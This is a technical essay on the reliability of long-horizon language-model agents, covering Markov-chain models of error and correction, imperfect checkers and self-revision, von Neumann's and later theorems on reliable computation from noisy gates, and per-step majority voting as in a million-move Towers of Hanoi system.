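Unlike the multiplicative model, a Markov chain can represent an agent that makes an error and then corrects it. The chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The smallest useful chain for agents has three states: on track, in error, and failed.

| Now | Next step: on track | Next step: in error | Next step: failed |
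|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| In error | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent on track makes an error with probability 0.05 per step. At each step in error, it corrects the error with probability 0.4, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays in error. If T is the probability of being on track and E is the probability of being in error, then one step later these probabilities are 0.95T + 0.4E and 0.05T + 0.5E. Repeating this calculation gives the middle column below.

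| Steps | On track if every error is final | On track in the three-state model | On track if no error is ever fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 84% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% | 89% |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10⁻²¹ % | 0.009% | 89% |

The last column settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 0.89, where errors are corrected as often as they occur. This is the ceiling from the second proposition in *Faith and Fate*, with the correction rate in place of the chance of recovering by luck. Correction greatly raises success at 100 steps in both columns, but in the middle column success still goes to zero, though more slowly than without correction.

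### The effective hazard

An agent in error at a given step fails at that step with probability b, recovers with probability r, or stays in error and faces the same odds again. The chance that the error ends in failure is therefore

b + (1 − r − b)b + (1 − r − b)²b + … = b / (r + b).

In the example this is 0.1/0.5, so one error in five becomes fatal. If errors are rare and start at a rate of q per step, the agent's hazard rate is about

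h ≈ q × b / (r + b),

the error rate times the share of errors that become fatal. That gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% per step. The exact long-run figure is 0.92%, slightly lower because an agent that is already in error can't start a new one. The half-life rises from 13.5 steps to about 75.

Recovery slows the decay but eliminates it only if b is exactly zero. Lowering b from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the half-life to more than 500 steps, but the agent still fails if the task is long enough.

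The share of errors that become fatal also depends on how quickly the agent corrects them. If correction takes twice as long, so that r falls from 0.4 to 0.2, that share rises from a fifth to a third.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the same three states with an error rate of 3% and a 5% chance per step that an uncorrected error turns fatal. Raising the correction rate from zero to 0.25 lifts the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the correction rate, which is too strong, because the long-run failure rate is also roughly proportional to the error rate. With the correction rate at 0.25, halving the error rate to 1.5% lengthens the half-life about as much as raising the correction rate to 0.55.

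### The general absorbing chain

An unfinished run can be in more than two states, since a real agent may be planning, searching, editing, testing or retrying. An absorbing Markov chain can represent these activities with any number of transient states. It also has absorbing states, which a run never leaves, and here these are success and failure. The multiplicative model is the special case with n transient states in a row, where the agent moves from each state to the next with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p.

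Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between passing states, leaving out the final ones. Row i, column j of Q multiplied by itself t times is the probability that a run starting in state i is in state j after t steps. Adding these up over all t gives

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. N is called the fundamental matrix, and each of its entries is the average number of steps that a run starting in one state spends in another before it ends. In the three-state example,

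| Start | Average steps on track | Average steps in error |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 100 | 10 |
| In error | 80 | 10 |

An agent that starts on track therefore lasts 110 steps on average, and spends 10 of them in error.

Calculating a success probability requires adding a finished state to the chain. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 0.02 probability of finishing the task at each step, which lowers its probability of staying on track from 0.95 to 0.93. The new fundamental matrix N gives an expected 33.3 steps on track for an agent that starts there, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a 67% chance of success. In general, if s lists the probability of finishing on the next step from each state, the success probabilities are N × s, and the probabilities of success within d steps are (I − Q^d) × N × s.

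For an agent that has just made an error in this chain, the same calculation gives a 26.7 × 0.02, or 53%, chance of completing the task. This is lower than the agent's 80% chance of correcting that error because it can make further errors afterwards. In studies that measure "recovery", the term sometimes refers to correcting the error and sometimes to completing the task.

### Starting again or redoing one step

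A system can also respond to errors from outside, by making the agent start again or by making it redo the step it got wrong. The costs are very different. Suppose a task needs n correct steps in a row and any error sends the agent back to the beginning. If E_k is the average number of steps needed to get k right in a row, then E_k = (E_{k−1} + 1)/p, because the agent first has to reach k − 1 and then gets one try at the next step. This adds up to

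E_n = (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p),

which grows exponentially with n. If a perfect check follows every step and the agent redoes only the steps that fail it, each step takes 1/p attempts on average and the task takes n/p. At 99% accuracy per step:

| Steps in the task | Restart as soon as an error occurs | Restart after a check at the end | Check and redo each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
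| 100 | 173 | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 23 million | 1,010 |

The last column leaves out the work of checking. If a check takes as much work as v steps, it is more efficient to check less often and redo a whole block when it fails. With blocks of k steps, the total work per step of the task is then (k + v)/(k × pᵏ), which is lowest when k is near √(v/(1 − p)). At 99% accuracy and v = 4, that means checking about every 20 steps, which takes 1.5 steps of work per step of the task, compared with 5 when every step is checked.

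In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive an exact version of this square-root rule, which engineers have long used to decide how often to save the progress of large computations. They tested it on GPT-6 Astra, using calibration data to forecast the most efficient interval between checks. On new data, the forecast was right for every checking overhead they tried. However, a program did the checking in their experiment, and most agent work has no such program.

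Redoing a step also assumes that the next attempt has a fresh chance of success. An agent that lacks the skill would repeat the step forever. The fault may also precede the step. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same error again.

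### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose the check rejects a wrong step with probability d and a correct step with probability f, and the agent redoes every rejected step. The probability that an accepted step is correct is

p′ = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

If accepted errors are final, success on the whole task is p′ⁿ, so it still decays exponentially with task length unless the check is perfect. With p = 0.99, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, accuracy per accepted step (p′) is 99.9%, and the half-life rises from 69 steps without a check to about 650. False alarms mostly add work, here raising the number of attempts on a 100-step task from 101 to 106.

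Checks used in practice can be much worse than that. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker that judged finished customer-service episodes in a retail setting rejected 83 of 137 wrong ones (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In an airline setting, it rejected the same percentage of wrong episodes but also 7 of the 17 correct ones. If a check on each step had the retail rejection rates, it would raise success on a 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step from 37% to only 62%.

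Repeating the check doesn't always help. If it misses 10% of errors by chance, a second pass leaves 1%, but if it misses them because it can't detect that kind of error, 10% remain however often it is repeated. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this with two pools of errors, detectable and blind. Rounds of correction shrink the detectable pool toward zero, but the error rate can't fall below the level set by the blind pool.

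A checker that rewrites steps is riskier than one that only sends them back, because it can damage correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the condition for a net gain. In words, the accuracy of steps improves only if

(1 − p) × (share of wrong steps repaired) > p × (share of correct steps spoiled).

A checker that repairs 56% of wrong steps and spoils 1% of correct ones helps an agent with 95% accuracy per step, because it adds 2.8 percentage points of accuracy and removes about 1. The same checker harms an agent with 99% accuracy, lowering its success rate on 100-step tasks from 37% to 24%. A more accurate agent therefore needs a checker that spoils far fewer correct steps. The paper also predicts that checking matters most on long chains of steps, but has no data that test this cleanly.

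### Models that revise their own answers

Researchers have measured both sides of that inequality for language models that revise their answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave each of two small models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. After receiving Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After receiving Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

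Starting accuracy matters as much as the rates in determining whether revision helps. At 75% accuracy, a revision has to correct wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones to keep accuracy from falling, and at 95%, 19 times the rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. In an older test, GPT-4's score on 200 school maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones.

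Repeated revision is a Markov chain with two states, right and wrong, and no final state. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out its accuracy after t rounds. Let k be the chance that a right answer stays right and g the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Then

accuracy after t rounds = U − (k − g)ᵗ × (U − starting accuracy), where U = g / (1 − k + g).

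If a model has a probability k = 0.95 of keeping a right answer in each round and a probability g = 0.2 of correcting a wrong one, its accuracy approaches 80% whatever it was at the start. A model that begins at 60% reaches 65% after one round and 75% after five. Accuracy approaches 100% only when k is 1, meaning the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues estimated k and g from a single round and used them to predict five rounds for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight sets of questions. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. But their set-up favours the theory, because the model saw only its latest answer each time, whereas an agent normally keeps the whole history of revisions. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared open-ended answers with multiple choice and found that models spoiled open-ended answers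 increasingly often as revisions accumulated, which a constant k can't describe.

### How often agents correct their errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of error correction by agents in *When to Intervene?*. They marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop software and websites. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. They counted an error as corrected if the agent removed it or worked around it without outside help.

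| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4%. If every uncorrected error were fatal and both models made errors equally often, this improvement would lengthen the half-life by nearly 60%.

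But uncorrected errors don't always make a task fail. Agents completed the task in 20.6% of the runs where they corrected none of their errors, and in only 60.0% of the runs where they corrected all of them. So the uncorrected share is at best a rough estimate of b/(r + b). Runs where agents corrected some of their errors succeeded no more often (18.0%) than runs where they corrected none, which is roughly what the chain predicts if one lasting error is usually enough to make a task fail.

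A stricter definition gives a lower figure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and biology, with models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and it never detected the mistake in 38.5%. Solving the task is harder than fixing one error, as the 53% and 80% in the worked example illustrate. Rahman and colleagues also excluded small slips by counting only mistakes that took the agent off every path to a solution.

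Recovery depended heavily on the kind of feedback agents received. Software agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because failing tests and error messages exposed the errors. Agents working in a terminal were more likely to notice a mistake and then stay stuck.

Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, and they describe errors as spreading. The three-state model produces a similar ratio without spreading. Its agent is in error 50% of the time one step after an error and 5% of the time one step after a good step, a ratio of 10, because errors take time to fix.

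Current models do badly at correcting errors that give no sign of failure. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. It restored the exact situation just after each error and had other models continue from there. The best of 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors it faced. It fully recovered in 16% of cases, which includes finishing the task and telling the user, if there is one, about the mistake. Most of the open-weight models corrected 1% or fewer of the errors.

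| Help given to GPT-6.1-sol | Errors corrected | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% |
| Told that it had made an error | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 43% | 27% |

These rates understate what agents can do with fixable errors. Dokme and colleagues showed that only 57 of the 129 errors could be fixed, and proved that 15 could not. The models also mostly continued from another model's history. Still, on errors with a known fix in two of the three test environments, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries even with a plan. In one environment, models later undid the fix in 13 of the 84 runs where they had corrected the error with a plan.

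Agents in failed runs often seem to have the information they need to correct their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate the 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. These figures don't give a correction rate, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent fixed its error and succeeded.

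### Fitting a chain to an agent's runs

A researcher can estimate the whole table of probabilities from an agent's logs instead of measuring one correction rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) presents a method for this, called TraceToChain.

The method describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into clusters and treats each cluster as a state, with labels such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". It then counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success and to failure, and adds one to every count so that transitions missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero. The fundamental matrix then gives the success probability for any limit on steps, and a rough estimate of how changing one state, such as by adding a backup search tool, would affect the whole run.

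The method accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Akaike information criterion to compare a model in which the next state depends only on the current state with one in which it also depends on the previous state. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps that successful runs take.

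The combined rule needs the Akaike test, which rejected all 15 artificial data sets in which the next state depended on the last two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of them. The combined rule also accepted all 30 data sets that came from a true chain.

The main validation used synthetic runs, which a program generated from a true absorbing chain, with some noise in the features, to resemble published summaries of agent failures. For each of seven agent designs, the researchers fitted chains to 200 runs and predicted the share of 200 other runs that would succeed by each step. The largest error for any design was 5.3 percentage points. This good fit shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not that agents behave like chains. The paper leaves tests on raw logs from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

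It warns that hidden differences between tasks make repeated runs agree more often than a single chain predicts. METR's runs show this pattern, and the warning probably applies to those logs too. One chain fitted to a whole collection of tasks would therefore get pass^k wrong even if it predicted the average success rate well.

### Where the Markov assumption fails

In the three-state model, an agent that has corrected an error is as likely to succeed as one that never made it. This is false under self-conditioning, when the old error stays in the context and makes another more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a similar pattern in SWE-agent with GPT-4, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Some of that gap would exist without self-conditioning, because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

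Correcting one error may also help an agent correct later ones. Duan and colleagues found that after agents corrected an error, they corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have learned the fix, or some types of error may just be common and easy to correct. Either way, a single correction rate for all errors would be wrong. A chain can account for earlier errors by splitting "on track" into several states, one for each relevant history, but the number of states grows quickly and each needs its own data.

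Step limits cause a different problem, because the model counts steps taken and an agent makes no progress while it is in error. Suppose a task needs 100 steps on track and no error is fatal in itself. At an error rate of 5% and a correction rate of 0.4, the agent makes about five errors and spends 2.5 steps on each, so the task takes about 112 steps. With a limit of 150 steps, nearly every run finishes. With a limit of 100, any error causes failure, as in the model without correction, and the success rate drops to 0.6%. The chance that an error is fatal therefore depends on when in the run it occurs. A chain can allow for this by including the number of steps left in its state.

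Errors also don't necessarily become fatal at a steady rate. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of their recorded runs state by state to see when repair stopped being possible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the erroneous action itself made repair impossible. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. For errors like these 14, b is 0 throughout. For errors like the nine, b is 1 at the first step, so faster correction would save none of them.

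Unnoticed errors are probably the most serious difficulty. The agent can't correct an error until something reveals it, so errors differ greatly in how long they last. In Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks, half of the corrected errors lasted no more than two steps, but one lasted 78. If all errors had the same chance of being corrected at every step, the longest of the 600 they timed would have lasted about 20 steps.

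Averaging over such differences makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose it immediately notices half of its errors and corrects them with probability 0.8 per step, but misses the other half and corrects them with probability 0.02. If b is 0.1 for both, 11% of the noticed errors and 83% of the unnoticed ones become fatal, or 47% overall. Putting the average correction rate of 0.41 into the formula gives only 20%, which overestimates the half-life by a factor of more than two. Fitting a chain to logs can lead to the same overestimate, because a command that did the wrong thing without returning an error code has the same tool type as one that worked, and the logs show no error code for either.

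## Theorems on reliable computation from unreliable parts

A system can correct unnoticed errors by computing the same result several times and taking the majority. This helps even in a long computation where both the copies and the vote can go wrong, as long as the parts fail rarely enough.

John von Neumann proved this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 that was published in 1956. He studied networks of simple components, each of which takes a few inputs of 0 or 1 and produces one output. He called these components organs, but engineers now call them gates. He assumed that a gate gives the wrong output with probability ε on every use, independently of everything else.

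The product rule for parts in series implies that a large network, including one of von Neumann's, will almost certainly contain failures. Von Neumann's networks still give the right answer even though many of their gates have failed.

### How a stored bit decays

The simplest long computation is to remember one bit. Suppose a gate reads its own last output and repeats it. After s cycles, the bit is still right with probability

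½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^s.

At an error rate of 1% per cycle, the probability of a correct output is 57% after 100 cycles. This is higher than the 37% chance of no errors because a second error can undo the first. As the number of cycles grows, the probability approaches one half, where the output no longer depends on the input. Von Neumann described the danger as more one of irrelevant results than of wrong ones.

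Now replace the single gate with a majority gate, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the three inputs should all be the same and each is wrong independently with probability η. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate may then reverse the result, so its output is wrong with probability

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

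If three independent copies of this output feed another majority gate, the new error rate is f(f(η)), and so on. What happens in the long run depends on the fixed points, the values of η for which f(η) = η. One of them is always ½. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation,

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0,

with the solutions

η = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε is below 1/6, these are two real numbers on either side of ½, and any starting error rate below ½ converges to the smaller one, η₀. When ε is 1/6 or more, the only fixed point is ½, and every starting error rate converges to it.

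The threshold is 1/6 because at that error rate the gate's noise cancels the improvement from voting. Suppose the inputs are slightly better than coin flips. A perfect vote among three multiplies their advantage by 1.5, and the gate's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so ε must be below 1/6.

The next table follows the error rate through successive layers of majority gates.

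| Layers | ε = 8%, starting at 1% | ε = 8%, starting at 30% | ε = 20%, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 26.1% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 18.6% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 42.1% |
| Limit | 10.7% | 10.7% | 50% |

For small ε, η₀ is about ε + 3ε². Gates with a 1% error rate can therefore hold a bit indefinitely at an error rate of 1.03%, whereas the single gate had nearly lost it after 100 cycles.

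### From remembering to computing

A vote preserves a bit but doesn't compute anything new. In a computing step, the correct inputs may differ (two 1s and a 0, for example), and a single wrong input can then change the output. The error rate after such a step can be as high as ε + 3η.

Von Neumann put one layer of votes before each computing step. The error rate stays under control if the votes remove at least as much error as the computing step adds:

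ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

This has a usable solution only if the gate error rate, ε, is below about 0.73%. At that limit, each output is wrong up to 6% of the time. Reducing the output error to 2% requires gates with an error rate of 0.41%.

The figure of 0.73% is specific to this construction. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) gives a limit of 9.47% if the votes are repeated before each computing step. At that rate, repeated votes can reduce the error to 13.5%, but the next computing step can raise it to 50%, which no vote can reduce.

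Every vote requires three independent copies of everything before it, so each extra layer roughly triples the network. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe, and he called the procedure impractical.

Copying also can't make the answer more reliable than the single gate that outputs it, which fails with probability ε.

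### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second construction avoids both problems by sending each signal on a bundle of N wires. The bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The answer is also a bundle, so one faulty gate at the end can't make it wrong.

Each operation has two stages. The first uses N gates in parallel on corresponding wires from the input bundles, which tends to increase the share of wrong wires. The second uses more gates to restore the bundle by combining wires from within it, which pushes the share of 1s back towards 0% or 100%. The wires are shuffled between stages because neighbouring wires may come from the same gate and be wrong together.

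With gates that compute NAND (the output is 0 only if both inputs are 1), this works for error rates below 1.07%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that an operation malfunctions falls very quickly as the bundle grows:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The editor of a 2010 edition recalculated these values from von Neumann's formula. The original figures were lower, by a factor of about three in the last row, but this difference has little effect on the bundle size needed.

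Von Neumann calculated the bundle size needed for two systems. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, performs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours. Limiting it to about one expected error in that time requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. His rough model of the human nervous system performs 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 10,000 years, and limiting it to one serious error in that time requires bundles of about 28,000 wires. The second system performs about two trillion times as many operations with bundles only twice as large.

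Lengthening a computation takes little extra hardware once the redundancy is in place, but the redundancy itself takes a great deal. The construction needs about three gates per wire, or some 42,000 gates for each gate in the original computer. Von Neumann thought this was out of the question with the technology of his day, but perhaps possible for neurons.

### How the cost grows

In both examples, the number of wires needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. If the chance of malfunction falls exponentially with N, a computation with ten times as many operations needs only a fixed number of extra wires, about 1,200 in von Neumann's case. A reliable network of roughly L × log L noisy gates can therefore replace a network of L perfect ones. According to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986), von Neumann had only a heuristic argument for this,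 and the Soviet mathematicians Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977), in *Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Self-correcting Arrangements of Unreliable Functional Elements*, also argued that some functions can't be computed reliably with less redundancy. Their proof had gaps. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, published the first correct proof they knew of.

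The proof concerns parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the n inputs are 1. Parity is the most fragile of functions, since changing any one input changes the answer. The first step is to show that one can treat some of a gate's errors as errors on the wires leading into it, each of which then fails with some probability δ. If an input reaches the network on m wires, all m are wrong with probability δ^m, and nothing downstream can tell. With m wires for every input, the chance of a correct answer is at most

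½ + ½ × (1 − 2δ^m)ⁿ.

For the limit to stay well above one half as the number of inputs n grows, δ^m has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n, so the number of wires per input, m, has to grow with the logarithm of n. For a million inputs and a δ of 1%, the limit is 57% with three wires per input and 99% with four.

Most functions aren't as fragile as this. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for "almost all" functions the noisy network is larger only by a constant factor. This has limited practical use, because almost all functions of n inputs need about 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise, so they can't be built once n reaches a hundred or so. But the result also covers many specific functions.

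Computing reliably with noisy gates takes more time as well as more gates. Pippenger's 1986 paper measures time by depth, the number of gates on the longest path through the network. With three-input gates that work at least 98.4% of the time, alternating one correcting layer with one computing layer is enough to keep the computation reliable, so the depth roughly doubles. As the gates improve, the slowdown approaches zero, because the network can do several computing steps between corrections.

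### Exact thresholds

Von Neumann showed that his own method fails when the gate error rate ε is above 1/6, but a better arrangement of gates might still have worked. Hajek and Weller proved that none does, at least among formulas (networks where each gate's output goes to only one place) built from three-input gates. They showed that when ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than the majority gate.

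The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Each gate has three inputs, so if a function depends on more than 3⁹ = 19,683 variables, at least one must pass through ten or more gates to reach the output. At an error rate of 20%, ten layers leave an error of at least 42%, as the last column of the table of layers shows. As the number of variables grows, the error approaches 50%.

Below 1/6, Hajek and Weller gave a construction that works for every function. The threshold for formulas of three-input gates is therefore exactly 1/6.

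Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, extended this to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

β_k = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The noise threshold is harder to find for gates with an even number of inputs, because a vote among the inputs can tie. For two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other set of two-input gates tolerates more noise.

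The exact thresholds are unknown for general circuits, in which one gate's output can feed many others. They can't be lower than those for formulas, since every formula is a circuit. Evans and Schulman had earlier shown that they are no higher than ½ − 1/(2√k).

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Upper limit for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
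| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Unger conjectured that 8.856% is also the threshold for circuits of two-input gates.

These thresholds use a weak definition of "reliable". A method counts as reliable if its error rate stays at or below some fixed level under 50% for every function, however large. Just under the threshold, that level can be high. For example, majority gates with an error rate of 16% store a bit with an error rate of 38%. A dependable answer requires gates with error rates well below the threshold, or many outputs to combine.

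The thresholds also depend on which gates fail. The 2018 paper *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* considers formulas whose AND and XOR gates have different error rates. If the AND gates fail more than one time in six, reliable computation is impossible even with nearly perfect XOR gates.

### Conversations and quantum computers

In the 1990s, Leonard Schulman proved a related theorem about two parties exchanging T bits over a noisy line. Ordinary error-correcting codes protect long blocks of data, but here each party's next message depends on the replies it has received so far, so neither can encode a long block in advance. A single undetected error could make the rest of the conversation useless.

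Schulman's solution was a code in which each transmitted symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. The two parties can therefore use later symbols to detect earlier errors and go back to the last point on which they agree. The conversation grows by only a constant factor, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with T. The theorem assumes that the line is noisy but both parties compute perfectly. In 1994, Sridhar Rajagopalan and Schulman extended the approach to networks of many processors.

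Quantum computers have a threshold theorem too. An unknown quantum state can't be copied and put to a vote, so a code spreads one quantum bit over several physical ones so that measurements can reveal an error without revealing the state. Building on work by Peter Shor, three groups independently proved that this can make a quantum computation as reliable as wanted if the physical error rate is below a threshold. They were Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or; Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek; and Alexei Kitaev. In the simplest scheme, each further level of coding squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%, one, two and three levels of coding give error rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰.

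### What the proofs need

The formula for the majority gate multiplies the error rates of its inputs, which is valid only if the inputs fail independently. Reliable computation in general doesn't require complete independence. Pippenger's 1986 construction tolerates gate error rates of up to about 9.5%, assuming that each gate works with at least a certain probability regardless of whether other gates have failed.

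Voting does not protect against failures that share a cause. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that all the copies flip together. The copies still agree after such a flip, so voting cannot detect the error. After 1,000 steps, the bit is right at most 57% of the time, however many copies there are and however reliable the gates are. The exponential decay returns, with the rate of shared failures in place of ε.

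Errors inside a network can also easily stop being independent. Von Neumann warned that when signals loop back to the gates they came from, a machine may retain errors and keep repeating them. His bundles depend on the shuffling to prevent this, and he only conjectured that a particular way of shuffling would work.

The second requirement is that errors are corrected throughout the computation, because information stored anywhere during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gács, 1986). If three copies of a bit are each held for 100 cycles by a single gate with an error rate of 1%, each copy is right 57% of the time at the end, and a single vote among them raises this only to 60%. Voting at every cycle raises it to 99%. A 2023 paper, *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, calls this alternation of computing and correcting the hallmark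 of von Neumann's construction.

Some of the proofs assume that the error rate is known exactly, although one would expect gates with lower error rates to do no harm. Hajek and Weller's construction for error rates below 1/6 steers the error towards a known value and relies on the error having that value. They call gates with an exactly known error rate "reliably unreliable". For gates whose error rates might be lower than stated by unknown amounts, they could show only that the threshold lies between 8.4% and 16.7%. Unger (2010) found the assumption of a known error rate unsatisfactory, because a manufacturer who can make only unreliable gates would have to make them all equally unreliable. Von Neumann called a constant ε unrealistic, since a real component's error rate may depend on its inputs, its age and its surroundings.

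Every gate also needs a known correct function. The construction starts with a network that would give the right answer if nothing failed, and protects it against failures. If that network computes the wrong function, the copies will agree on the wrong answer. Voting also requires correct copies to produce identical outputs, so that any disagreement indicates an error. Hajek and Weller let the network read each input any number of times without error, so their theorem doesn't protect against wrong inputs.

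If a single noisy gate reduces a bundle of wires to a one-bit answer, that answer is again wrong with probability at least ε, the gate's own error probability.

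## Voting and decomposition in language-model agents

An agent can use von Neumann's idea by generating several answers at each step and acting on the most common one. Suppose a single answer is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of three answers is then wrong 0.7% of the time, and a majority of seven 0.02%. On a 100-step task that fails if any step is wrong, the success rate rises from 0.6% with one answer per step to 48% with three and 98% with seven.

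The agents have to vote at every step. There is only a 4% chance that any of seven complete runs of the same task would be fully correct, so a vote held at the end would rarely include a right answer among the options.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

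Their system, MAKER, makes separate model calls for every move. Each call gets the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software passes the winning answer to the calls for the next move. The calls don't include the reasoning behind earlier moves, so the context doesn't grow and earlier reasoning mistakes can't influence new answers.

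MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, which is above one half, and all the wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case). The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting s moves right. For a target success rate t, the lead required is

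k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At MAKER's measured error rate of 0.22% per move, an agent that samples each move once has a half-life of about 315 moves, and its chance of finishing the puzzle is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰³. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 0.6%, and a lead of three raises it to 98.9%. For a billion moves, a lead of four would be enough for a 95% chance of success.

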